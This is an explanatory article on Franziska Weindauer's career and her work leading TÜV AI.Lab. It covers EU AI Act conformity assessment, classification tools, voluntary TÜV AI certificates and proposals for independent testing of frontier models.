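# Franziska Weindauer: career and work as head of TÜV AI.Lab

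## Education, policy posts and the founding of TÜV AI.Lab, up to 2023

Franziska Weindauer is the chief executive of TÜV AI.Lab, a Berlin company that develops ways of testing artificial intelligence systems against European law. Five German inspection companies founded it in October 2023, while the European Union was still negotiating that law, the EU AI Act. Weindauer came to the job from politics, having worked for a member of the European Parliament, for the industry association Bitkom and in the German Federal Chancellery. Her published biographies mention no engineering training.

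### The TÜV organisations

Most people in Germany know the TÜV (*Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association) from the car inspection. Every two years, an inspector checks the car for dangerous faults, and a car with serious ones does not pass until someone has repaired it. In *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will*, an article in the weekly Die Zeit, Juergens (2026) describes the owner of an old VW Polo hoping that the inspector will miss the rattling exhaust, but notes that people can get into a car more or less without fear because someone has already dealt with the obvious risks.

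Inspectors at these organisations also throw hailstones at solar panels, expose batteries to extreme heat and drive over charging cables for electric cars. They ask what could go wrong, design a physical test for it and compare the result with a limit. Designing the test is harder for AI. A program that ranks job applicants may treat one group unfairly, or may work well on its developers' data and badly on anyone else's, and there is no obvious equivalent test for these faults.

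The TÜV name is shared by separate companies that compete for customers. TÜV SÜD (2025) traces its history to an association for inspecting steam boilers, founded in 1866, and now employs around 30,000 people in about 50 countries. TÜV NORD has more than 14,000 employees, according to heise online's *TÜV Nord develops test methods for AI and LLMs*. The companies' association, the TÜV-Verband, represents them in politics. The TÜV-Verband and TÜV AI.Lab are separate bodies, but they are easy to confuse because the association used the lab's name first.

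### Conformity assessment and the AI Act

Under EU law, the manufacturer of a lift or a medical device must show that the product meets the legal requirements before selling it, through a procedure called conformity assessment. The law states these requirements fairly generally, and technical standards supply the detail. The TÜV-Verband's *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog* (2022) explains that the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write these standards, checks the result and publishes it in the EU's Official Journal. Once the technical documentation is complete and the product conforms to every applicable law, the manufacturer issues a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which appears on most electrical goods in Europe.

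Manufacturers carry out the whole assessment themselves for many products. For riskier ones, the law requires an outside organisation that a state has designated and continues to supervise, known in EU law as a notified body. Several TÜV organisations do this work for products such as lifts and medical devices. The TÜV-Verband describes such a body as neutral because it neither develops nor uses the product, and points to accreditation, a recurring official check of its staff, test equipment and working methods. The association's conclusion that there is no conflict of interest is slightly too strong, since the manufacturer usually chooses and pays the notified body, and state supervision exists partly to stop that relationship from influencing the assessment.

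The AI Act carries this system over to software. In slides for a meeting on AI in medium-sized businesses, Weindauer and von Janowski (2024), in *Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis*, stress that the law regulates applications of AI and leaves the technology as such alone. It also exempts research and development. The duties depend on the risk of the use, in four classes:

| Class | Examples | Consequence |
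| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable risk | a short list of uses | banned since February 2025 |
| High risk | medicine, critical infrastructure, personnel decisions | strict requirements on transparency, security and oversight |
| Limited risk | chatbots | transparency duties |
| Minimal risk | simple games | no specific duties |

The examples come from TÜV SÜD, which says fines for breaking the rules can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue. General-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks, have separate rules. Because the law regulates uses, the same underlying model can carry light duties in a customer-service chatbot and heavy ones in a tool that screens job applications. Somebody therefore has to classify each product before anyone can test it, which is as much a legal question as a technical one.

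The act lets many providers of high-risk systems assess these themselves, without an outside test. TÜV SÜD simplifies this in a short notice on the CE mark, where it tells companies that products in the higher risk classes need a notified body.

### A career in policy

Three short biographies cover Weindauer's earlier career. The fullest is MIT Sloan Management Review's *Franziska Weindauer*, a profile for the magazine's panel of AI experts. The other two, AIDAQ's *Franziska Weindauer* and Project A's *Franziska Weindauer*, are speaker notes. All three list the Chancellery first, then Bitkom, then the European Parliament. Such biographies usually start with the most recent post, so she probably worked at the Parliament first, then at Bitkom, then at the Chancellery. But none of them gives dates, and their wording is so similar that they probably draw on one text, so their agreement is weaker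 evidence than three independent accounts would be.

Weindauer's field was European studies, which combines the politics, law and history of Europe, particularly the EU. She attended universities in the Netherlands, the UK and Turkey. The biographies don't give the names of the universities or her degrees, so it is unclear whether each stay ended in a degree or was an exchange. The subject leads fairly directly to the kind of work she went on to do. A graduate of Maastricht University, with which Weindauer has no known connection, recalls learning to draft briefing notes and chair seminars, then interning with a member of the European Parliament, who hired the graduate as an assistant.

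AIDAQ and Project A both refer to the member of parliament Weindauer worked for only as a "key MEP", without giving a name, party or committee. Her title, "adviser", doesn't show what kind of post she held, because the European Parliament has several formal categories of assistant, including accredited assistants, who work at the Parliament itself, and local assistants, who work in the member's home country. A European Parliament leaflet for trainees (2025) lists research and preparing files first among the tasks in a member's office. China Observers' *Invisible but Influential* (2025), a study of how assistants can shape the Parliament's agenda on China, calls accredited assistants the institution's backbone and says they work largely behind the scenes.

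When the Commission proposes a law, a committee of the Parliament appoints one member to lead on it, the political groups table amendments, and the Parliament then negotiates the final wording with the national governments. The member's staff read the drafts, hear from lobbyists and prepare amendments. This work shows them how vague phrases get into a law and who wanted them there, which is useful to anyone who later has to turn those phrases into tests.

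Weindauer was head of policy at Bitkom, an association that represents digital companies. Its 148-page entry in the German lobby register, Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists membership fees first among its sources of funding. Part of Bitkom's policy work is commenting on draft laws. Its *Digitale Dienste Gesetz* (2023) responds to a ministry's draft of the German law that applies the EU's Digital Services Act, and sets out the changes its members want, starting with the new coordinating authority for digital services. Nothing links Weindauer to that paper, and without dates for her time at Bitkom, nobody can credit her with any particular position the association took.

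Her third post was as a senior adviser on digital policy in the Federal Chancellery, the office of the German head of government. Her civil service rank is not clear from the English title. Chancellery staff follow the bills that ministries write and help settle disputes between them before the cabinet decides. Such disputes are common in digital policy because no single ministry has had sole responsibility for it. Bitkom's *Cheat Sheet Digitalpolitik* (2025), an overview of pending laws and projects, opens with a section on shared responsibilities that lists a planned national data institute under both the interior and economics ministries.

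Weindauer may have worked on the AI Act as an adviser in that office, since the Commission proposed it in April 2021 and the German government needed a common position on it. For her three earlier posts, the biographies name no law that she worked on and mention no work on AI. They do show that she had seen European and German lawmaking from inside a parliament, a government and a lobby for the companies whose products the TÜV organisations now hoped to test.

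### From association project to company

The lab existed in some form before the company was founded. The TÜV-Verband mentioned its own "TÜV AI Lab" in written answers for a September 2022 hearing on the draft AI Act in the digital committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament. The project was to identify the technical and regulatory requirements that AI brings and to follow the development of standards for testing safety-critical systems. According to klicksafe's *TÜV MeetUp* (2023), the notice of a panel discussion on certifying AI, Dirk Schlesinger was head of the lab by February 2023. He was also chief digital officer of TÜV SÜD.

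In October 2023 TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD, TÜV Hessen and TÜV Thüringen turned the idea into a jointly owned company. TÜV SÜD and EUSAiR's *TÜV AI.Lab GmbH*, a partner page of a European research project, state its purpose in nearly the same words. The lab's job is to turn what the law demands of AI into something inspectors can check, by developing "quantifiable conformity criteria" and test methods and helping to write standards. The wider aim is for Europe to become a "hotspot" for AI that is safe and that people can trust. If a law requires a system to be sufficiently accurate, for example, an inspector needs to know which kind of accuracy to measure, on what data, and where the limit lies.

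The founding descriptions give no reason why competitors funded the lab together, beyond its purpose, but the TÜV-Verband's answers of 2022 suggest some. The association conceded that turning ethical principles into practical test tools still needed more effort from lawmakers and standards bodies, so no owner would have been giving away a finished method. It also argued that the AI Act would work uniformly across Europe only if all testing bodies were equally competent. If each TÜV organisation had invented its own criteria, a provider could have chosen the mildest, and a certificate from any of them would have been worth less.

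The unfinished law gave the owners another motive, though this is an inference. Under the 2022 drafts, providers of most high-risk systems on the act's list of sensitive uses could declare conformity themselves. An outside test was compulsory only for biometric identification, and only where the provider had not applied harmonised standards. The association wanted much more compulsory testing. In October 2023 the owners could not know how much the final text would require, and splitting the cost five ways reduced the risk for each of them. Sharing the lab also gave them one expert voice while others were still writing the standards.

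The lab's owners continued to compete over the services themselves. On 31 October 2023, in the same month the lab was founded, TÜV SÜD (2023) announced that it was expanding its own quality services for AI, including a "readiness assessment" that the company Mindsigns Health had been the first to complete. At a press conference where TÜV NORD presented plans for testing large language models, the technology behind chatbots, its chief executive, Dirk Stenkamp, said the group aims to be a pioneer in test methods for AI, heise online reported. The line between the owners' shared groundwork and their own commercial interests is evidently not sharp. A joint company was also not the only option. TÜV AUSTRIA, which is not among the lab's owners, had set up its own AI testing company with a software research centre in Hagenberg a few months earlier, as Land Oberösterreich (2023) announced.

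Within weeks the new lab had work that did not depend on the AI Act. In November 2023 the federal minister Volker Wissing announced MISSION KI, an initiative to develop quality standards for AI and a voluntary seal. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Neu gegründete Initiative MISSION KI entwickelt Gütesiegel für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) lists the lab as a partner, along with the institute itself, the consultancy PwC, the engineering association VDE and others. The seal was partly for applications outside the high-risk class, which would have few duties under the act beyond transparency.

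### The appointment

EUSAiR lists Weindauer as chief executive, but neither it nor the three biographies give the date she took over. Schlesinger still headed the association's project in February 2023, and by 19 September 2024 Weindauer was presenting the AI Act to businesses with Alexander von Janowski, the lab's certification manager, so the change most likely happened between those dates. None of these sources establishes whether she ran the company from its first day or gives the owners' reasons for choosing her.

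The owners chose someone who had spent her career around legislation, perhaps because the harder problem in 2023 was to find out what the law would require, influence the standards that would spell it out, and get five competitors to agree on how to interpret it. If they had thought of the lab mainly as a place for inventing measurement techniques, an engineer or a computer scientist would have been the natural choice. The five companies may also have found an outsider easier to accept than a manager from one of them. Others could do the technical work. EUSAiR lists an "AI Solution Architect", Leonie Löbenberg, next to von Janowski.

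Her own account of what companies lack is consistent with this guess but does not prove it. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that she did not think organisations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI, and compared most of them to a rabbit in the headlights. She named two causes, a shortage of knowledge and qualified staff, and a lack of frameworks and guidelines from experts. The lab was founded to supply something close to the second, so one would expect its chief executive to give this answer.

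## Explaining the EU AI Act and building tests, 2024 and 2025

In early 2024, MIT Sloan Management Review asked a panel of AI experts whether organisations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI. Weindauer chose "disagree" and compared most organisations to a rabbit in the headlights. She explained that they knew something was coming but did not know how to use the AI systems already around them, let alone how to handle the risks.

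The page with her answer is undated, but she answered by April 2024, probably in the first months of that year. The magazine's summary of the panel, *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management*, refers to a report on third-party AI tools as last year's. The consultancy BCG (2023), which runs the panel with the magazine, announced that report in June 2023. A blog post, *Risk Management and AI* (2024), quoted the summary in April 2024. The summary also calls her the lab's chief executive, so she had taken over by then.

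Most of the panel shared her view, with 62 percent disagreeing or strongly disagreeing. Idoia Salazar of OdiseIA gave nearly the same reasons as Weindauer, citing a lack of accepted standards and a shortage of experts. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute raised a more awkward problem for a testing lab. He said people were still trying out different methods, and nobody had shown that they work. If so, more frameworks would not help much until someone had checked that the companies following them end up with safer systems.

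### The session at DIN

On 19 September 2024, seven weeks after the AI Act entered into force, Weindauer and von Janowski explained it to medium-sized businesses at an event of DIN, the German standards body. They covered the four risk classes, with social scoring as the example of a banned use, and the separate rules for general-purpose models. Monitoring duties apply to models with "systemic risk", while the others mainly need documentation.

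One slide explains why AI is hard to test. Boiler inspectors can draw on decades of failure statistics. For AI models, Weindauer and von Janowski wrote, nobody can calculate a probability of failure, and there is little experience from earlier tests. That is slightly too absolute, because a tester can measure how often a model errs on a given set of cases, though the error rate may be quite different on other cases. They added that there are few standard test methods and metrics, and that research on testing general-purpose models is at an early stage. Developers also change their systems often, and some systems keep learning after release, so a certificate for one version may not hold for the next. They concluded that AI needs continuous monitoring and some repeat certification, and that testers have to rethink the certification process.

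Participants then classified AI systems with a decision tree. It starts with whether the field of use appears in Annex I of the act, which lists EU product laws, or in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses. If it does, the next question is whether the system merely assists. This is shorthand for four exceptions to Annex III:

- carrying out a narrow procedural task
- improving work that a human has already finished
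- spotting patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human review
- preparing an assessment

A system that does more than this counts as high-risk, and the annex it falls under determines who tests it. In the tree, providers check Annex III systems internally. Systems under Section A of Annex I, which covers lifts, toys and medical devices, need an outside test. Those under Section B, which covers cars and aircraft, face no requirements for now. All other systems fall into one of the two lower classes, depending on whether they interact directly with people, generate content that nobody revises, or recognise emotions. According to the slide, the tree is a simple heuristic that leaves out some exceptions.

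Some of the slides were out of date. Their article numbers for banned systems (5), high-risk systems (6) and transparency duties (50) match the final law, but the number for minimal risk, Article 69, comes from a draft. In the final law, Article 69 concerns experts whom national authorities can consult, and the voluntary measures for low-risk systems are in Article 95, as *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a study of German start-ups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, notes. TÜV SÜD also used the draft number in a notice about a test mark for AI. One of the timelines at DIN still gave August 2024 as the expected month of the law's publication, although the law was already in force.

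A worse mistake is that the slides list only seven of the eight areas in Annex III and leave out employment. An earlier slide gives HR systems as the example of high risk, so the speakers must have known that hiring belonged on the list. But a participant who checked only the list for a CV-screening tool would have put it in the wrong class.

The agenda also includes a technical test of fairness requirements, but the published slides don't cover it, so it is unclear which test the two demonstrated. The choice matters because a hiring tool can pass one fairness test and fail another. A tester could compare the shares of women and men the tool recommends, or how often it rejects qualified candidates from each group.

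Bitkom's *Assessing AI* (2025) lists Weindauer as giving a 20-minute masterclass on AI conformity and quality on 17 September 2025, at a Berlin summit organised by her former employer.

### Who has to test a high-risk system

Article 43 of the act assigns each high-risk system to a conformity assessment procedure. Software that reads CVs and ranks applicants, for example, is high-risk unless an exception applies, because hiring is one of the Annex III areas. The exceptions do not cover systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by their personal data normally counts as profiling. A company that sells such software can therefore rarely avoid the high-risk category by arguing that the software only prepares the recruiter's decision.

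The company then has to do its own assessment of the software. According to the European Commission's online edition of *Article 43*, providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas "shall follow" a procedure called internal control, which involves no notified body. So the company cannot choose an outside assessment as its legal route, though it can still buy a voluntary test. According to VDE's *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), the company has to check its own quality management, the technical documentation, and every requirement for high-risk systems, including the suitability of the training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It has to repeat the assessment if the software changes substantially.

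If a manufacturer builds AI into an infusion pump to stop the pump when the dose looks dangerous, the AI is a safety component of a medical device. It is high-risk if medical device law requires an outside assessment of the pump, as it normally does for this kind of device. The notified body that examines the pump then also examines the AI in the same procedure.

Here the AI Act relies on the product law rather than on a test of its own for how dangerous the AI is. If the product law lets the manufacturer assess a device itself, the AI inside is not classed as high-risk, and neither the strict requirements nor an outside test applies. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, object that adding AI can make a harmless product riskier, and that a classification written for the product without AI does not account for this. They work at the German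 Accreditation Body, which checks the competence of testing organisations, but write in their own names. Their strongest example is custom-made medical software, which can support life-or-death decisions and belong to the highest device class, yet need no outside assessment, because the law exempts custom-made devices other than certain implants.

The routes look like this:

| System | Who assesses it under the AI Act |
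| --- | --- |
| Biometric systems | the provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| The other seven Annex III areas, such as hiring and education | the provider |
| Products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | whoever the product law names |
| Products under Annex I, Section B, such as cars | nobody yet; the sector's own law is to cover this |

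At DIN, Weindauer and von Janowski seem to have extended outside testing slightly beyond what Article 43 requires, by grouping law enforcement and migration with biometric systems. The article places these two areas under internal control. They affect outside testing only when police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, in which case a public authority replaces the notified body.

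The share of high-risk AI systems that escape compulsory outside testing depends on what companies build. The appliedAI Institute for Europe classified 559 German AI start-ups by their riskiest product, using a language model and then human review, and found 142 with a high-risk system. On the most natural reading of its chart, 12 of these came under Annex I and 54 under Annex III. The other 76 also had transparency duties, and the chart does not divide them by annex. Among the 66 clear cases, about four in five came under Annex III, where only biometric systems can need a notified body. Most of these start-ups would never have to undergo a TÜV inspection, though the Annex III share is probably lower in the whole economy, since makers of medical equipment and machines are often large, old companies.

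*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) has since changed the product route. It makes clear that a manufacturer does not need a notified body merely because a product contains high-risk AI, if the product law allows another route. It also moves machinery from Section A to Section B and postpones the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Jacobs and colleagues had complained that notified bodies could approve some products without examining the manufacturer's quality management, and feared that the planned amendment would fix this but drop the examination of the AI system itself. The final text is stricter than the earlier rules on this point and requires both examinations.

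### The Risk Navigator

The lab built the AI Act Risk Navigator, a free online questionnaire for companies that have to classify their own products. TÜV SÜD, which offers a version under its own name, describes it as a series of multiple-choice questions with references to the legal text, meant for people without much legal training. The company says the result does not replace a legal evaluation.

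TÜV SÜD does not list the questions, but a similar tool gives a good idea of what they have to cover. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built one at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich. It asks, in this order:

1. Does the act apply, because the system is on the EU market, its output is in use there or it affects people there, and is it free of exemptions such as military use?
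2. Is it an AI system in the legal sense, which infers its answers instead of only following fixed rules?
3. Does its purpose match one of the banned practices?
4. Is it a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under the laws in Annex I?
5. Does it belong to an Annex III use, and if so, does an exception apply, and does it profile people?
6. Does it interact directly with people, generate text or images, recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features?

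A high-risk system can therefore have transparency duties as well. The DIN decision tree stops once it classifies a system as high-risk, so it would miss these duties. Such cases are common if 76 of the 142 high-risk start-ups have both kinds of duty.

It is less clear whether people get the right answer from such tools. Schnitzer and colleagues tried theirs with 78 employees of one very large company, first watching 11 of them use it and then letting the other 67 work alone. The participants struggled with the legal definitions and the scope of the law, and clear explanations and practical examples helped. The three researchers mention the TÜV tool, but knew of no systematic analysis of how well it or its competitors work. Better wording also cannot resolve every case. The appliedAI Institute had to leave out another 69 start-ups because their public descriptions lacked details or because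 the class depended on how a customer would use the product. A company knows its own software better than an outside researcher, but it may not know how its customers will use it.

### MISSION KI

The MISSION KI project planned a voluntary seal that could have helped careful providers of low-risk AI stand out from careless ones. Two years after the project was announced, VDE (2025) reported the launch in Berlin of a quality standard for such systems and a digital testing portal. It is not clear which parts came from the lab.

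*MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, explains the procedure, though the OECD does not vet these entries. The company first describes what its system does and where it will run. It then rates the level of protection the use needs as high, moderate or low in six areas: data quality and protection, non-discrimination, transparency, human oversight, reliability, and security against attacks on AI. Reliability always counts. In software that distributes electricity, for example, discrimination hardly matters, but transparency comes first because operators and regulators need to understand why power went where it did.

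The standard breaks each area down into criteria, the criteria into indicators, and the indicators into things an assessor can observe. The company grades each observation from A to D and supports the grade with documents and technical tests. It then combines the grades for each criterion and compares the result with the protection need. Where the need is high, any grade below A on a criterion fails the system. The result is valid only for the version tested, and lapses if the purpose or conditions of use change materially.

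The weak point is that the company can do all of this itself, since an outside check is optional. It decides how high the need is before it grades its own work, and a lower need makes the test easier to pass. The OECD entry describes a pass only as a sign that the measures look appropriate. It gives no figure for the remaining risk and does not mention a seal. This may be about as much as a small company will do voluntarily, but it is much less than people associate with a TÜV sticker on a car.

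### EUSAiR

The lab's third project concerns AI systems that are not yet on the market. In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests such a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision, following a plan agreed by both. The AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one sandbox. *EUSAiR*, a press release by the project partner ALLAI, presents the project as support for these countries, funded by the European Commission and led by an Italian supercomputing centre. It describes the lab's role as helping to develop operational requirements and compliance standards, which is close to the purpose for which the lab was founded by its owners.

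From October 2025 to April 2026, the project ran pilots in which AI providers and regulators tested real use cases against the act, according to the European Commission's *AI Regulatory Sandboxes*. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* lists the German regulator as a participant. Unlike slides and questionnaires, the pilots could show the lab where a requirement stops making sense when applied to an actual product. The timing turned out badly, because the amended act moved the countries' deadline for having their sandboxes running from 2 August 2026 to August 2027, after the project ends. CINECA, an Italian computing consortium, gives the project's end date as 30 November 2026.

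### Who issues the certificates

The lab does not appear to have issued certificates itself in 2024 or 2025, even though von Janowski's title was "Manager AI Certification". According to TÜV SÜD, the lab develops criteria and test methods, while TÜV SÜD sells certifications under its own name, including for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within a company. TÜV SÜD also awards its own test mark to low-risk AI, such as factory robots that coordinate their routes. The MISSION KI standard, which TÜV SÜD's joint company helped to write, covers the same part of the market.

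The owners would also carry out the compulsory assessments where they already work as notified bodies for medical devices or lifts. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, such bodies can examine the AI in these products if the authorities have checked certain aspects of their competence, but they must apply for a separate designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The owners seem to differ in how much AI expertise they keep in-house. TÜV SÜD was developing its own quality framework for AI in 2020, three years before the lab existed, whereas TÜV NORD has pooled all its AI expertise in the lab, as heise online reported.

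## The case for independent assessment in 2026

The strict duties for high-risk AI, which TÜV AI.Lab had been preparing for since its founding, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing them less than nine months before that date. While the EU negotiated, the TÜV organisations worked on a voluntary certificate, and in the autumn the lab and the TÜV-Verband called for outside tests of the most capable AI models. Weindauer's part in this public argument is unclear.

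### The Digital Omnibus

The European Parliament approved an amended version of the proposal on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). National governments approved it in the Council on 29 June. Their announcement, carried by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) as *Artificial Intelligence*, gives stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, until 2 December 2027, sixteen months longer than before. High-risk AI inside products has until 2 August 2028, a year longer. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline for stand-alone systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*.

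The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons. The technical standards and the national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment were late, which made compliance a heavier burden than expected. This argument is reasonable, because without a standard a company has to guess, for example, how accurate its system must be, and it may have to redo its tests and paperwork once the standard appears. A manufacturer that needs an outside assessment also can't get one if no authority has designated anybody to do it.

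Companies had asked for this delay. Bitkom's *Position Paper on the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) lists a fast "stop-the-clock" for the high-risk duties as its top priority. In *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, German industry went further and asked the Commission to postpone or ease digital rules until 36 months after the standards are available. Regulated companies have seats on the standards committees, so slow work there would have postponed their own duties. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies and testers can plan for these, but the original problem will return if the standards are not ready by December 2027.

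The TÜV-Verband sent papers on the proposal to members of the Bundestag, the Chancellery and four ministries in February and March 2026. Its entry in the German lobby register, TÜV-Verband's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), summarises its aims as legal certainty, workable procedures for designating testing bodies, and a quick build-up of national testing and supervision. It also says that simplification must not lower the protection of consumers, safety and fundamental rights. The summary does not mention the new dates. In a separate paper on accreditation, the association accepted part of the argument for delay. It wrote that companies can lawfully sell their products on time only if accreditation is available on time, and it named the AI Act as one of the areas concerned.

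The TÜV-Verband seems to have objected more to the changes to the content. In September it warned against hollowing out the AI Act any "further", so it evidently thought the Omnibus had already done so to some extent. One change narrows the term "safety component", which decides whether AI inside many products counts as high-risk. The AI must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and the provider determines that purpose. In a lift, a system that detects a person in the doorway would still count, but one that shortens waiting times would not. The waiting-time system doesn't need a notified body, but providers now have a reason to describe borderline systems as convenience features. According to Parliament's summary, such features are exempt from the high-risk duties only if their failure poses no risk to health or safety.

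Germany's trade union confederation, the DGB, raised a different objection. Its *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Gewerkschaftsbundes* supported simpler rules in principle but argued that the Commission's proposals would leave existing legal uncertainty in place indefinitely and could seriously interfere with employees' personal rights. The fixed dates partly address the uncertainty, but the duties don't start until December 2027, which doesn't help someone whose application a program rejects in 2026.

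The delay gave the lab more time to refine its criteria while the standards took shape. But companies that had planned to prepare for August 2026 could now put this off, and the lab's owners would probably wait longer for income from compulsory AI assessments. Weindauer's view of the delay is not known. In the 2024 slides, she and von Janowski had told businesses that few standard test methods existed, which is a reason to wait, but also that AI needs continuous monitoring, which favours starting sooner.

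### A voluntary certificate

A voluntary certificate does not depend on the EU's timetable. On 7 September 2026, the TÜV organisations announced a joint AI certificate in TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*. It was intended to give companies solid evidence of quality and safety to show customers and business partners, and to be available from the end of 2026. On 26 November, the heads of the TÜV organisations launched the programme at the TÜV AICon conference in Berlin. TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* gave 2027 as the start of regular operation, slightly later than first announced.

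The lab developed the procedures, as Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, reports for the technology site mobiFlip. There are three certificates, and a company can choose any of them separately:

| Certificate | What the assessors check |
| --- | --- |
| AI Core Check | basic quality and safety requirements, for systems outside the high-risk class |
| AI Risk Coverage | the risks of a particular use and how the provider limits them, using documents and on-site checks |
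| AI Assurance | in addition, selected properties of the system, such as how well it copes with unexpected inputs |

Going by this description, only AI Assurance clearly includes tests of how the system itself behaves. The provider of a chatbot for care advice could earn the AI Risk Coverage certificate for having good procedures to catch wrong answers, without anyone outside the company measuring how often the answers are wrong. Hesse says a certificate has to show what the assessors tested. That will be difficult, since most people who see TÜV on a product will think of the car inspection and won't look up which of the three certificates it has.

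Three organisations took part in the pilot: the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of the state of Baden-Württemberg, and CoPilot Pflege, whose name refers to nursing care. The TÜV organisations launched the programme before finalising its criteria, which are due to draw on the participants' experience. The police are the most interesting participant because law enforcement is one of the sensitive areas in which the AI Act mostly lets providers assess their own systems. If the police system is high-risk, a voluntary certificate would add an outside check that the law does not require, but the provider would still have to do the legal assessment.

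The lab's owners also still compete in this market. The AI Core Check covers much the same systems as TÜV SÜD's own mark for low-risk AI. The test programmes for that mark consider energy efficiency, robustness, data handling and functional safety, according to Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI*. A buyer comparing two warehouse robots could find a different seal on each and have no easy way to tell which was harder to get.

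The association backed both announcements with surveys. In September it reported that 79 percent of Germans feared incalculable risks from AI, and that only 53 percent of people who use AI trusted its answers to be correct. Both figures come from a study by the association itself. More is known about the design of the survey it cited in November, for which the polling institute forsa questioned a representative sample of 1,009 people aged 16 and over. Hesse reports these results:

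- 90 percent saw risks in AI that nobody can currently assess.
- 73 percent thought voluntary certificates and seals from independent bodies important.
- 55 percent trusted independent testing organisations most to check the safety of AI.
- 6 percent trusted the manufacturers most.

With a sample of this size, chance alone can shift a figure by about three points. The rise from 79 to 90 percent is probably too large to be chance, but the two surveys may have worded the question differently, so it doesn't show that fear grew. The trust figures are better evidence for the association's case, since they suggest that a manufacturer's own assurance convinces hardly anyone, but they can't show whether TÜV tests make AI safer. The survey also didn't ask companies, which are the customers for the certificate. *Frontier-KI*, an article in *manage it*, a magazine for IT managers, cites another 2026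 study, in which 52 percent of companies using AI said that they test their applications. The rest may be potential customers, or they may not want to pay for testing.

### Tests for frontier models

A company that offers an AI adviser usually builds it on a general-purpose model from a much larger developer, often an American one. An inspector who certifies the adviser learns little about what the underlying model could do if others used it.

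On 21 September 2026, the TÜV-Verband demanded compulsory tests for especially capable models before they come to market. Dirk Stenkamp, president of the association and chief executive of TÜV NORD, cited recent security incidents as evidence of the danger. The association said public authorities could do the testing, or independent testing organisations could do it on the state's behalf. It also wanted more resources for the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, and for the AI Safety and Security Institute in Berlin.

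Around the beginning of November, the lab and the TÜV-Verband published a white paper together. TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten* summarises the demands as independent tests, Europe's own capacity to carry them out, and a binding international safety framework. Under the proposal, testers would examine a model during development, again before release, and then continuously in operation, assessing its abilities, safeguards and conditions of use together. This makes sense because the same ability can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to a programmer, but an agent with the same skill and access to a power station's controls could be dangerous.

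For such cases the white paper recommends involving testing organisations that know the sector, such as industrial plant, transport or energy. It also calls for Germany and Europe to be able to judge models developed elsewhere without relying on the developers' word. Besides expertise, testing a model before release would also require the developer to hand it over, and Europe's main way to compel a foreign developer is to bar untested models from its market. Some developers might then release their models later in Europe, or not at all.

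These are joint positions of the two organisations. Weindauer heads one of the publishers, but the association's description of the white paper does not name her, so it is unclear which ideas are hers.

The AI Act already has rules for these models, which *Manage it* distinguishes from the proposal. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Omnibus did not postpone any of this, and ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, points out that the AI Office's full enforcement role still began on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus also strengthened the office, which now has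 sole responsibility for most systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, and which can inspect companies on site.

Under these rules, however, the developer evaluates its own model. The AI Office can ask independent experts to examine a model, but no developer needs an outside body's approval before releasing one. The TÜV side wants to change that.

In July 2023, seven American developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test their AI systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts. The promise was voluntary and gave no outside body the power to stop a release. The TÜV-Verband's September proposal would go further by binding every developer of such models and having the testers work for the state.

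### Objections to paid testing

Testing companies earn money when a law requires tests, and they lobby for such laws. The full German title of the TÜV-Verband's register entry on the Omnibus ends with *im Sinne der Prüfstellen*, roughly "in the interest of the testing bodies". In June 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) registered an entry with the same title and description, which still had the association's name where its own should have been. The rival testing company DEKRA (2026) followed eleven days later. Some of the demands concern the testers' own costs. In an older entry, *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2024), the TÜV-Verband asked for "no double notification", so that a body already designated for medical devices, for example, would not need a second designation for AI. The association got only part of this, since such bodies still need a separate designation.

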